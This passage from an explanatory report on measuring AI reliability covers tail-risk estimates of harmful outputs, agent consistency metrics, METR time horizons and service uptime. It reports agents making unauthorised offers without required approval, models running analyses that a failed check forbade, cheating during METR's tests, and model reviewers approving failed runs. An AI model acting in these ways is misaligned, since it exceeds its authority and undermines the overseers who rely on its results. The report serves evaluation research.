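But the method is hardest to check for the rarest failures, where it is most useful. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 answers drawn from the real model. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, a sample that size should contain only one on average. Some of their estimates were below one in a billion, far too low to confirm by direct sampling.

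They also found that small changes in wording could greatly change the risk. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the riskiest paraphrase it was 19%, about 200,000 times as high. An estimate for one wording may therefore be little help in predicting the risk when users ask the same thing in their own words.

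Estimates for many wordings are more useful. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the paraphrased requests to closely predict the highest risk among the other 70%. If they split the data by individual paraphrase, as their description suggests, nearly every question appeared in both parts. Predicting the risk of new questions would be harder.

The method requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that works without the weights and estimates how often prompts make a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources. It found such prompts for all 12 models in the study. The estimates differed substantially between models and between sets of prompts, so the probability of a rare failure means little unless the tester specifies which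 prompts it covers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) adapts other sampling methods from statistical physics, but according to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of stories rather than safety.

All these estimates also depend on a judge that can recognise the failure. Extra samples reduce random error, but they don't help if the judge consistently misses a certain kind of harm. A capable model could produce harmful answers that the judge mistakes for safe ones. Angell and colleagues tested only single messages, on models that do not reason before answering, so their percentages may not apply to long conversations or to current reasoning models.

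### Measuring how bad the tail is

Rare failures also differ in severity. Suppose testers score ten answers from each of two models for harm, from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme).

| | Ten harm scores, in order | Mean | 80% quantile | Mean of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Model B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 7, 9 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

A quantile is the value that a given share of the results do not exceed. Eight of Model B's ten scores are 1 or lower, so its 80% quantile is 1. In finance, this figure is called the value at risk. The last column shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst results, here the worst two of ten.

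The two models have the same mean, and the 80% quantile makes Model B look safer because it does not reflect how high the two worst scores are. Only CVaR shows that Model B's worst answers are far more harmful. However, the quantile and CVaR both depend on the choice of cut-off. With a 90% quantile, Model B would score 7 and look worse than Model A.

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) applied CVaR to 11 language models. Each model answered 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, and three models, two of them among the 11, judged the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers combined the judgements into a risk score for each answer, then calculated each model's mean score and the average of its worst 5%, or about 45 prompts. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two and gives the approximate share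 of each model's total risk that came from those worst prompts.

| Model | Mean risk score | Mean of the worst 5% | Share of total risk from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 19% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a slightly worse tail, with a CVaR 8% higher, so the choice between them depends on which figure matters more. The scores Abhishek and colleagues publish for the 11 models don't show a more than twofold difference in the tail between models with similar means, although their abstract says such differences can occur. Ranking all 11 by CVaR instead of the mean only swaps Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

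In this study, the mean was a good guide to which models had the worst tails. The tail figures better show how risk is distributed within each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest mean, but about half of its total risk came from 5% of prompts, while Llama's risk was spread much more widely. As a model improves, its remaining risk may become more concentrated, which would make its average less representative of any particular answer.

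SHARP used one answer per prompt, so it can miss harmful answers that appear only when a prompt is repeated. Its prompts were also chosen for their sensitivity, so the worst 5% of them don't represent the worst 5% of ordinary use.

### Training against the tail

Developers can also use tail measures to train a model. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to improve its worst answers, with an adjustable setting for what fraction of answers counts as the worst. A small fraction emphasizes rare disasters and might suit medical advice, while a larger one is closer to the ordinary average and might suit casual conversation, where too much caution makes a model less useful.

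Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a new task, can weaken the model's safeguards. A common precaution is to limit the average loss of safety over a set of examples. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) instead limit how many safety examples can get worse, and they prove that limiting the average is a weak guarantee. If the average loss may not exceed μ, and a loss above τ on any one example is unacceptable, then any share of examples below μ ÷ τ can still be unacceptable. With an average limit of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, that is almost 10% of the examples. If improvements on some examples can offset losses on others, limiting the average does not limit the share of unacceptable examples at all.

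Their method aims to keep the share of examples that lose more than a set amount below 5%. At each training step, it estimates whether the planned change would break this limit and, if so, makes the smallest correction that should prevent it. The researchers tested it by fine-tuning three models on data in which half of the examples were harmful, then sending them 700 new harmful prompts. These are the shares of harmful responses after training on a task that involved classifying the sentiment of film reviews:

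| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the tail limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The method prevented nearly all the damage from fine-tuning. Accuracy on the task was at most about two percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, except on mathematics problems, where Qwen-3.5-4B solved 26.7% with the limit and 63.3% without it. The extra calculations also roughly doubled the time per training step.

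These results provide less evidence about rare failures than the method's aim suggests, because the models still gave harmful responses to between a third and three-quarters of the test prompts. Preserving the earlier level of safety was also a low standard for Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, because preparatory safety training had made both score worse than the original models. SafeLoRA, a rival method that does not target the tail, had a slightly lower 90% quantile of harm for Qwen-3.5-4B (0.721 against 0.726) and a clearly lower one for Qwen-3.5-9B (0.771 against 0.836). A fairer test of the central idea would run the same training method twice, once with a limit on average harm and once with a limit on the tail.

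## Does an agent with a high success rate succeed every time?

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. Testers usually report its mean success rate, the share of all runs in which it reached the goal. A company that wants an agent to do the same job every day needs to know more than the mean, because a mean of 80% could come from an agent that is unreliable on every task or from one that always succeeds on most tasks and always fails on the rest.

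### At least once or every time

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds in at least one of k repeated runs, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on models that write code, and pass^k to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

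If p is the chance of success on a given task, and runs succeed or fail independently, then

pass@k = average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = average over all tasks of pᵏ

Independence is a simplification, since an outage, for example, can stop many runs at once.

| | Mean success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | almost 100% | 17% |
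| Agent B always succeeds on four-fifths of tasks and never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

These two agents are the extremes. Any agent with a mean of 80% has a pass^8 between 17% and 80%, and only repeated runs of the same tasks can show where it falls in that range. Agent B's owner can find out which tasks it can't do and give them to someone else. Agent A can fail any task, but a second attempt will usually succeed.

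Both measures depend on k. The same agent's pass^k falls as k rises, so a pass^3 from one test isn't comparable with a pass^8 from another.

### Why eight successes in ten gives 2.2%

Testers don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. The usual estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, give the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and only one of them avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%.

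Raising the observed 80% to the eighth power would give 17% instead. The method that gives the lower figure is correct on average. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 80%, so its true pass^8 is 17%. If testers repeated the ten-run experiment many times, the estimates from this method would average 17%.

| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Usual estimate of pass^8 | Observed rate to the eighth power |
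|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% | under 6% |
| *Average over all experiments* | | *17%* | *29%* |

The simpler calculation gives too high an estimate on average. The usual estimate is right on average, but only because it is very low after most experiments and very high after a few, so it works well over many tasks but poorly for one. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten runs are too few to establish that.

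Their results show how sensitive the estimate is. They ran a customer-service agent 16 times on each combination of a task and a simulated customer personality. When the task was to check whether a customer was eligible for a refund, the agent succeeded in 88% to 94% of runs, depending on the personality, but its pass^8 ranged from 23% to 50%. With 16 runs, 94% means one failure and 88% means two, so one more failure cut the estimate by more than half.

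### The best agent in an office

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday office work. In each of 100 tasks, the agent spends a simulated working day in a job such as customer service or auditing, and another language model plays its colleagues. The technical work is easy, and the hard part is knowing whose approval the agent needs, what it may promise and what it should keep private. A run passes only if the agent takes every action the task's checks require and none that they forbid.

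The researchers ran 11 models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, three times on each task. GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort did best, passing 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On 94 tasks, all three of its runs received a grade.

| Result over three runs | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every time | 47 | 50.0% |
| Passed once or twice | 32 | 34.0% |
| Never passed | 15 | 16.0% |

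Astra therefore passed 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs (pass@3) and 50.0% in all three (pass^3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%). If it had had the same 68.2% chance of passing every task, it would have passed about 97% of them at least once and 32% every time. It actually passed fewer tasks at least once and more tasks every time, so its failures depend partly on the task and partly vary from run to run.

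In 16 of the 32 inconsistent tasks, the agent did something the task prohibited in at least one failing run. In one task, the agent plays a television programming director who has to move an advertiser's show. It passed every check in one run, but in the other two it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. It later tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the advertiser had already read it. One of the failing runs met 11 of the task's 12 checks, so an average over checks would have given it 92% despite the unauthorised offer.

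Across nine models, higher reasoning effort reduced failures to take a required action by 30%, but reduced failures to hold back by only 10%. A model's mean score can therefore rise mostly because it finishes more of the required work.

The 50% measures success on tasks that are hard for agents, not on office work in general, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed while they were building the test. The tasks are hard for people too. Professionals working alone passed only 6.2% of their days, although they were new to the company and the clock ran at eight times normal speed. However, the language model that graded the runs was slightly lenient. In a review of 150 runs, it passed eight that human reviewers failed and made no other errors.

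### Measuring consistency separately

An agent can have a low pass^k because it is inconsistent or because it can't do the tasks at all. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the two with a measure called outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded on a task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. In the earlier example, Agent A would score 0.36 in the long run and Agent B would score 1, although both have a mean of 80%. Using few runs inflates the score. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2, because chance alone makes some tasks look consistent.

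Outcome consistency is one of 12 metrics that the researchers, all at Princeton University, group into four areas:

- Consistency also covers whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
- Robustness is how well it copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changes in data formats.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

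The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks from a test called GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. They left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Most models handled faulty tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded. The models' confidence ratings became more accurate on average, but on GAIA they were no better than before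 at separating successes from failures. The study used only two tests, with one software setup for each, so it is better evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy than of the size of the gap.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but they leave safety out. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

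where a severe violation counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. If its other three scores were all 0.80, including safety would raise its overall score to about 0.85. The researchers therefore report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint. But the safety score is still an average, and an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. For τ-bench, they also publish the number of violations at each level of severity, which does distinguish the two.

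An agent can also be consistent because it keeps making the same mistake. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) gave 13 models industrial data to analyse, including some data too flawed for the next step to be valid. On average, the models were right 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. If nine in ten decisions called for continuing, these rates would give an overall accuracy of about 85%. In 174 cases, a model correctly reported the failed check and then ran the forbidden analysis anyway. Telling the models that they were allowed to stop raised one model's accuracy from 23% to 79% when it should have stopped or changed course. But that model also began to stop when it should have continued, and its accuracy on those decisions fell from 82% to 67%.

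### What makes an agent inconsistent

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One agent, based on GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. The researchers tested whether randomness, unclear instructions or changes of plan could explain the inconsistency.

Removing randomness from the model's choice of words was not a reliable fix. It raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. The computer also varies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen.

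Rewriting the instructions to spell out what counted as success helped more. A vague request can have several reasonable interpretations, and an agent may choose a different one each time. In another experiment, the researchers kept the original wording but allowed up to five retries, with or without an explanation of what had gone wrong.

| pass^3 | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries without explanation | Retries with explanation |
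|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clear instructions worked slightly better than several attempts with vague ones. These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would get, because both the rewritten instructions and the explanations drew on the test's grading rules. An ordinary user may not notice that a task has failed, let alone know why.

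The agents' plans also mattered. The researchers had a model study earlier runs and write a plan for the agent to follow in later runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1%, but Claude's had fallen slightly.

### How the required success rate changes task length

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can handle. Human experts first do the tasks, which are mostly in software, to establish how long each one takes. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% success rate.

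Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals. These are four of the models released that year:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
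| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon by a factor of four to ten. It can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap so much that neither difference is certain.

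Part of the gap comes from the choice of curve. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both limits applied to Claude Mythos Preview, its 50% horizon would be about 11 hours and its 80% horizon about 6 hours, less than a factor of two apart. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes, so the same ratio between two horizons can represent very different gaps in ability.

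An 80% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on any one task may be higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never on another third and sometimes on the rest. This puts it somewhere between Agent A and Agent B. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

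How cheating is scored can affect a model's time horizon even more than the required success rate does. According to Metavert, METR could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

The horizons also describe a particular mixture of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these useful. Results inside AI companies also vary by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run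 checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% for checking on training runs and about 25% for complex code that runs trained models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that the task lengths at 80% success extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those Google measured. The exact ratios depend on the extrapolation and on how each company measures its work, but gaps this large make it risky to apply a time horizon from one set of tasks to another.

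### When one success is enough

For some work, pass@k is the right measure because failed attempts do no harm and a reliable check can identify a successful one. If an agent is looking for a mathematical proof and a computer can check each attempt, 99 failures waste only time and money as long as the hundredth attempt succeeds. The same is true when an agent is writing a program that has thorough tests.

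A person can choose which of an agent's outputs to use, provided they see them before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. If the television agent had only drafted its email, the sales manager could have read it and deleted the unauthorised offer before it was sent.

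The reviewer also has to recognise a failure, which can be difficult. Barres and colleagues asked five language models whether agents had handled their working days well, without showing them the checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed. They reviewed the two days with the unauthorised offer 30 times in total and approved every time. With reviewers like these, the chance of getting a good result could be far below pass@k.

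Retries help least when a failed attempt can do permanent damage. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of attempts, fails harmlessly in 25% and does something irreversible, such as deleting a customer's records, in the other 5%. It tries up to five times and stops at the first success.

| | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success with no damage | 70% | 93% |
| Irreversible damage | 5% | 6.7% |
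| pass@k | 70% | 99.8% |

Retrying turns most of the harmless failures into successes, but it also gives the agent more chances to do damage. The pass@5 of 99.8% includes tasks where the agent succeeds only after an earlier attempt has deleted the records.

For an agent that can send money or delete files without approval, pass^k is a better measure, but it still counts an unfinished report and a deleted database as equal failures. The share of runs with an irreversible error should be reported separately. If such errors are rare, three runs per task are too few to estimate that share, just as small tests miss rare harmful answers.

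## What does an uptime figure tell a user?

Even a perfectly consistent agent is useless while the service it runs on is down. Providers report how often that happens as availability, or uptime, which in its general form is

availability = good service ÷ total service demanded

Engineers often describe availability by its number of nines, so 99.9% is "three nines".

| Availability | Downtime in a 90-day quarter |
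|---|---|
| 99% | 21.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 99.99% | 13 minutes |
| 99.999% | 78 seconds |

The table assumes that a service is always either fully up or fully down. Large services are usually somewhere in between, so providers have to decide what to count.

### Counting minutes and counting requests

A provider that counts minutes divides the time the service was up by the total time. It needs a rule for when a partly broken service counts as down. Hauer and colleagues give the example of Google's contract for its office software, which counted a period as downtime if more than 5% of user requests failed. Under that rule, a service with an error rate of 0.0001% or 5% counts as up, and one with an error rate of 5.1% or 99% counts as down. A minute of downtime in the middle of the night also counts as much as one at the busiest time of day.

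The success ratio, which is the number of successful requests divided by all requests, avoids the threshold and falls further when more requests fail. But it gives more weight to heavy users, and Google's most active users are often 1,000 times as active as its least active ones. It also depends on what people do during an outage.

Suppose a service is down for three hours and then up for three. While it is up, its users send 1,000 requests an hour. If they send only 100 an hour during the outage, to check whether it is over, the success ratio (the share of requests that succeed) is 3,000 ÷ 3,300, or 91%. If their software automatically retries 10,000 times an hour during the outage, the ratio is 3,000 ÷ 33,000, or 9%, although the service was down for just as long.

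### Measuring each user's time

Google's alternative, called user-uptime, counts time but takes its evidence from requests. It works in four steps.

1. Treat every request as a test of whether the service is working for that user.
2. After a successful request, count the time until the user's next request as uptime. After a failed one, count it as downtime.
3. If the gap between two requests is longer than a cutoff, assume the user was away and ignore the gap. For Gmail the cutoff is 30 minutes, because 99% of gaps are shorter than that.
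4. Add up the results for all users:

user-uptime = (all users' uptime) ÷ (all users' uptime + all users' downtime)

Suppose someone's email works at 9:00, fails at 9:10 and on four retries over the next eight minutes, and works again at 9:20 and 9:30. The person then leaves until the afternoon. That makes 20 minutes of uptime and 10 of downtime, so user-uptime is 67%. Only three of the eight requests succeeded, so the success ratio is 38%.

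Hauer and colleagues tested two metrics, success ratio and user-uptime, on 10,000 simulated users during an hour with a 15-minute outage. Without retries, both metrics averaged about the correct 75%, but user-uptime varied much less between simulations. When users retried failed requests, only the success ratio fell below the true figure.

User-uptime weights users only roughly equally, though the researchers describe it as weighting them all equally. The formula adds up minutes, so someone who works in Gmail all day still counts for more than someone who opens it briefly. It does remove the extra weight of a program that sends hundreds of requests a minute.

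Sending automatic test requests at regular intervals would be simpler. Google tried this for years but could not make the tests represent real use, because its applications have hundreds of kinds of operation. In one Gmail outage, for example, attachments failed while most other operations kept working.

### Reporting the worst hour

User-uptime still doesn't show whether a service fails for ten seconds every hour or for six hours once a quarter, because availability is 99.72% in both cases.

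Hauer and colleagues therefore calculate availability for every window length, from a minute to the whole quarter, and report the worst window of each length:

score for length w = lowest availability in any window of length w

If both services fail completely during their outages and people use them evenly around the clock, the scores are:

| Length of window | Ten seconds every hour | Six hours once a quarter |
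|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 83% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 99.72% | 0% |
| 6 hours | 99.72% | 0% |
| 1 day | 99.72% | 75% |
| 1 week | 99.72% | 96.4% |
| 90 days | 99.72% | 99.72% |

The window length at which the score starts to recover shows roughly how long the worst outage lasted. In one of Google's examples, availability over a quarter was 99.991%, but the curve showed that it had dropped to 92% for about two hours.

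The method also showed that two Google products with the same monthly availability needed different repairs. Most of the unavailability of Hangouts, a messaging service, came from one four-hour episode. Drive, which stores files, had many short failures and would keep having them every month until engineers fixed the cause.

The older success ratio and the newer user-uptime can be more useful together than either is alone. During a 30-day period of trouble at Google Drive, each seemed to show one long incident. Plotted together, the two curves diverged on day 18. The attempted repair had introduced a different fault, which changed how users' software retried failed requests, and the gap between the curves led engineers to the new fault.

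Preparation takes the most work. Google needed about a year to introduce the system across its office products, and spent most of that time deciding which operations to include and which failures a user might notice. The calculation also requires a log of each user's requests, so outsiders have to rely on what a provider publishes.

### What AI companies' status pages count

OpenAI warns on its status page that it reports availability "at an aggregate level across all tiers, models and error types", and that individual customers may have a different experience. The page gives one figure for each group of products and one for each component in the group. The last column below converts these figures to time, assuming a 90-day window.

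| | Uptime | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all 16 components | 99.26% | 16 hours |
| ChatGPT's agent | 99.55% | 9.7 hours |
| ChatGPT conversations | 99.95% | 65 minutes |
| APIs (access for developers' software), all 14 components | 99.97% | 39 minutes |

The overall uptime figure for ChatGPT is lower than the figure for any of its components, so it cannot be their average. OpenAI probably counts ChatGPT as down whenever any component is down. The components' shortfalls from 100% add up to 0.80 percentage points and the overall shortfall is 0.74, which fits this explanation if few of the failures overlapped. Someone who used ChatGPT only for conversations would then have lost about an hour, rather than the 16 hours implied by the overall figure.

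Under such a rule, the overall figure tends to fall as a company adds features, even if no existing feature gets worse. For December 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91% for ChatGPT, which then had 12 components. The drop to 99.26% may come partly from having more components that can fail.

The uptime figure for a single component still combines different groups of users. In February, an incident raised error rates for business customers, according to the title of OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT Conversations for Business and Enterprise Customers* (2026). OpenAI's *Elevated errors with GPT-6 conversations on paid ChatGPT plans* (2026) describes an incident in November that affected paying users of its newest models. Both incidents count towards the same uptime figure for conversations, which also covers free users.

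Anthropic (2026) reported 99.36% uptime for claude.ai over the 90 days to 26 August, equivalent to 13.8 hours of downtime. Its incident list for the last 15 of those days includes about 20 hours of problems with models, sign-in or Claude Code, excluding a fault in connections to Google's office software, so Anthropic can't have counted all of these incidents as full downtime for claude.ai. Counting them only in part is reasonable because many affected only some models or requests, but people who relied on Fable 5 or Opus 5 had a worse fortnight than the average suggests.

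A whole model can disappear without much effect on the uptime figure. IsDown (2026), a site that collects providers' incident notices, lists Anthropic's suspension of access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, which was still in force on 16 June. Four days is 4.4% of a 90-day window, so if claude.ai had counted as down throughout, its uptime could have been at most 95.6%. But claude.ai was up because other models still worked, even though Fable 5 was unavailable.

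Independent trackers reach very different results from the same kinds of notices. Pingoru (2026) counts the hours in which Anthropic had any incident open, however minor. APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude down?* (2026) combines Anthropic's reports with checks it runs itself every five minutes.

| Measure of Claude's reliability | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime of claude.ai, from Anthropic | 90 days to 26 August | 99.36% |
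| Hours with an incident open, from Pingoru | June | 51% |
| Hours with an incident open, from Pingoru | August | 4% |
| Uptime, from APIStatus.watch | 90 days to 23 October | 85.33% |
| Days with an incident, from APIStatus.watch | 90 days to 23 October | 44 of 90 |

The suspension of Fable 5 probably explains much of June's 51%. Most of the difference between the 85.33% and Anthropic's 99.36% must come from the counting rule. The 85.33% covers a later period, but Claude's downtime is unlikely to have grown 20-fold, and Pingoru recorded open incidents in only 1% to 2% of hours in September and October.

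An uptime figure can depend heavily on whether degraded service counts as downtime. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage history* (2026) gives an uptime of 83.53% for about ten days in September, based on 13 incidents that lasted 40 hours in total. Eleven of these were periods of "degraded" service, and the other two were partial outages that lasted about two hours in total. Counting only the partial outages as downtime would have given an uptime of about 99.2%.

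### Up for some people, down for others

At 14:45 UTC on 29 September 2026, Claude was working for some uses and not for others, so no threshold for counting that minute as up or down could be correct for every user. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), existing conversations had mostly recovered by then, but many users couldn't sign in, start a new chat or upload a file. Anthropic asked people who were signed in not to sign out.

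In November, Anthropic (2026) reported a 66-hour fault that affected Apple account sign-in on the iPhone app, mainly for new accounts. User-uptime might miss such a failure too, because someone who cannot create an account may never appear in the logs as a user.

Separate uptime figures also don't show whether two services fail together, which matters to anyone who keeps one as a backup for the other. If two services are each up 99.3% of the time and fail independently, both will be down for about six minutes in 90 days. If they always fail at the same time, they will both be down for about 15 hours. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, reported that three competing chatbots failed at once one morning in September. One such morning doesn't establish how often failures coincide, but it suggests that the six-minute estimate is too low.

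### Working, but worse

A service can answer every request and still get worse, and availability metrics don't measure this. For about six weeks in March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that its work had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Who it affected |
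|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, so the model thought for less time | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Sessions with those models, once idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April to 20 April (4 days) | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

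Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, because long thinking could make the program seem frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting gave slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users disagreed with the tradeoff, and Anthropic later said it was the wrong choice.

The bug came from a change meant to save money and time for users who returned to an old session. The program was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but it then deleted the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but no longer had its reasons for earlier choices, which made it forgetful and repetitive.

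From 26 March to 7 April, someone who resumed an old session could be affected by two of the changes at once, with both lower effort and missing reasoning. None of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April, and developers who used the models directly through the API were never affected. Anthropic says the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation", which it could not at first distinguish from the normal variation in complaints.

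An overall average can hide a bug like this when it affects few sessions. If one session in 20 sits idle for an hour, and the bug lowers the success rate in those sessions from 80% to 60%, the overall rate falls only to 79%. An evaluation that runs every task without a break includes no such sessions, so the bug wouldn't change its score.

Anthropic's evaluations and everyday use didn't reproduce the problems at first. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. An unrelated experiment on internal servers then made it harder to reproduce. A change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

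The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing. It limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

Users found some of the evidence themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code towards editing first. Anthropic has not confirmed every claim in the audit, but the symptoms match the causes the company identified. InfoQ also quotes a user's warning that people notice a decline when they work with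 the model directly, but that in an automated process it can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

Anthropic promised several remedies:

- More of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Every change to the program's standing instructions will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model.
- Changes that might make the model less capable will also have a waiting period and a gradual release.
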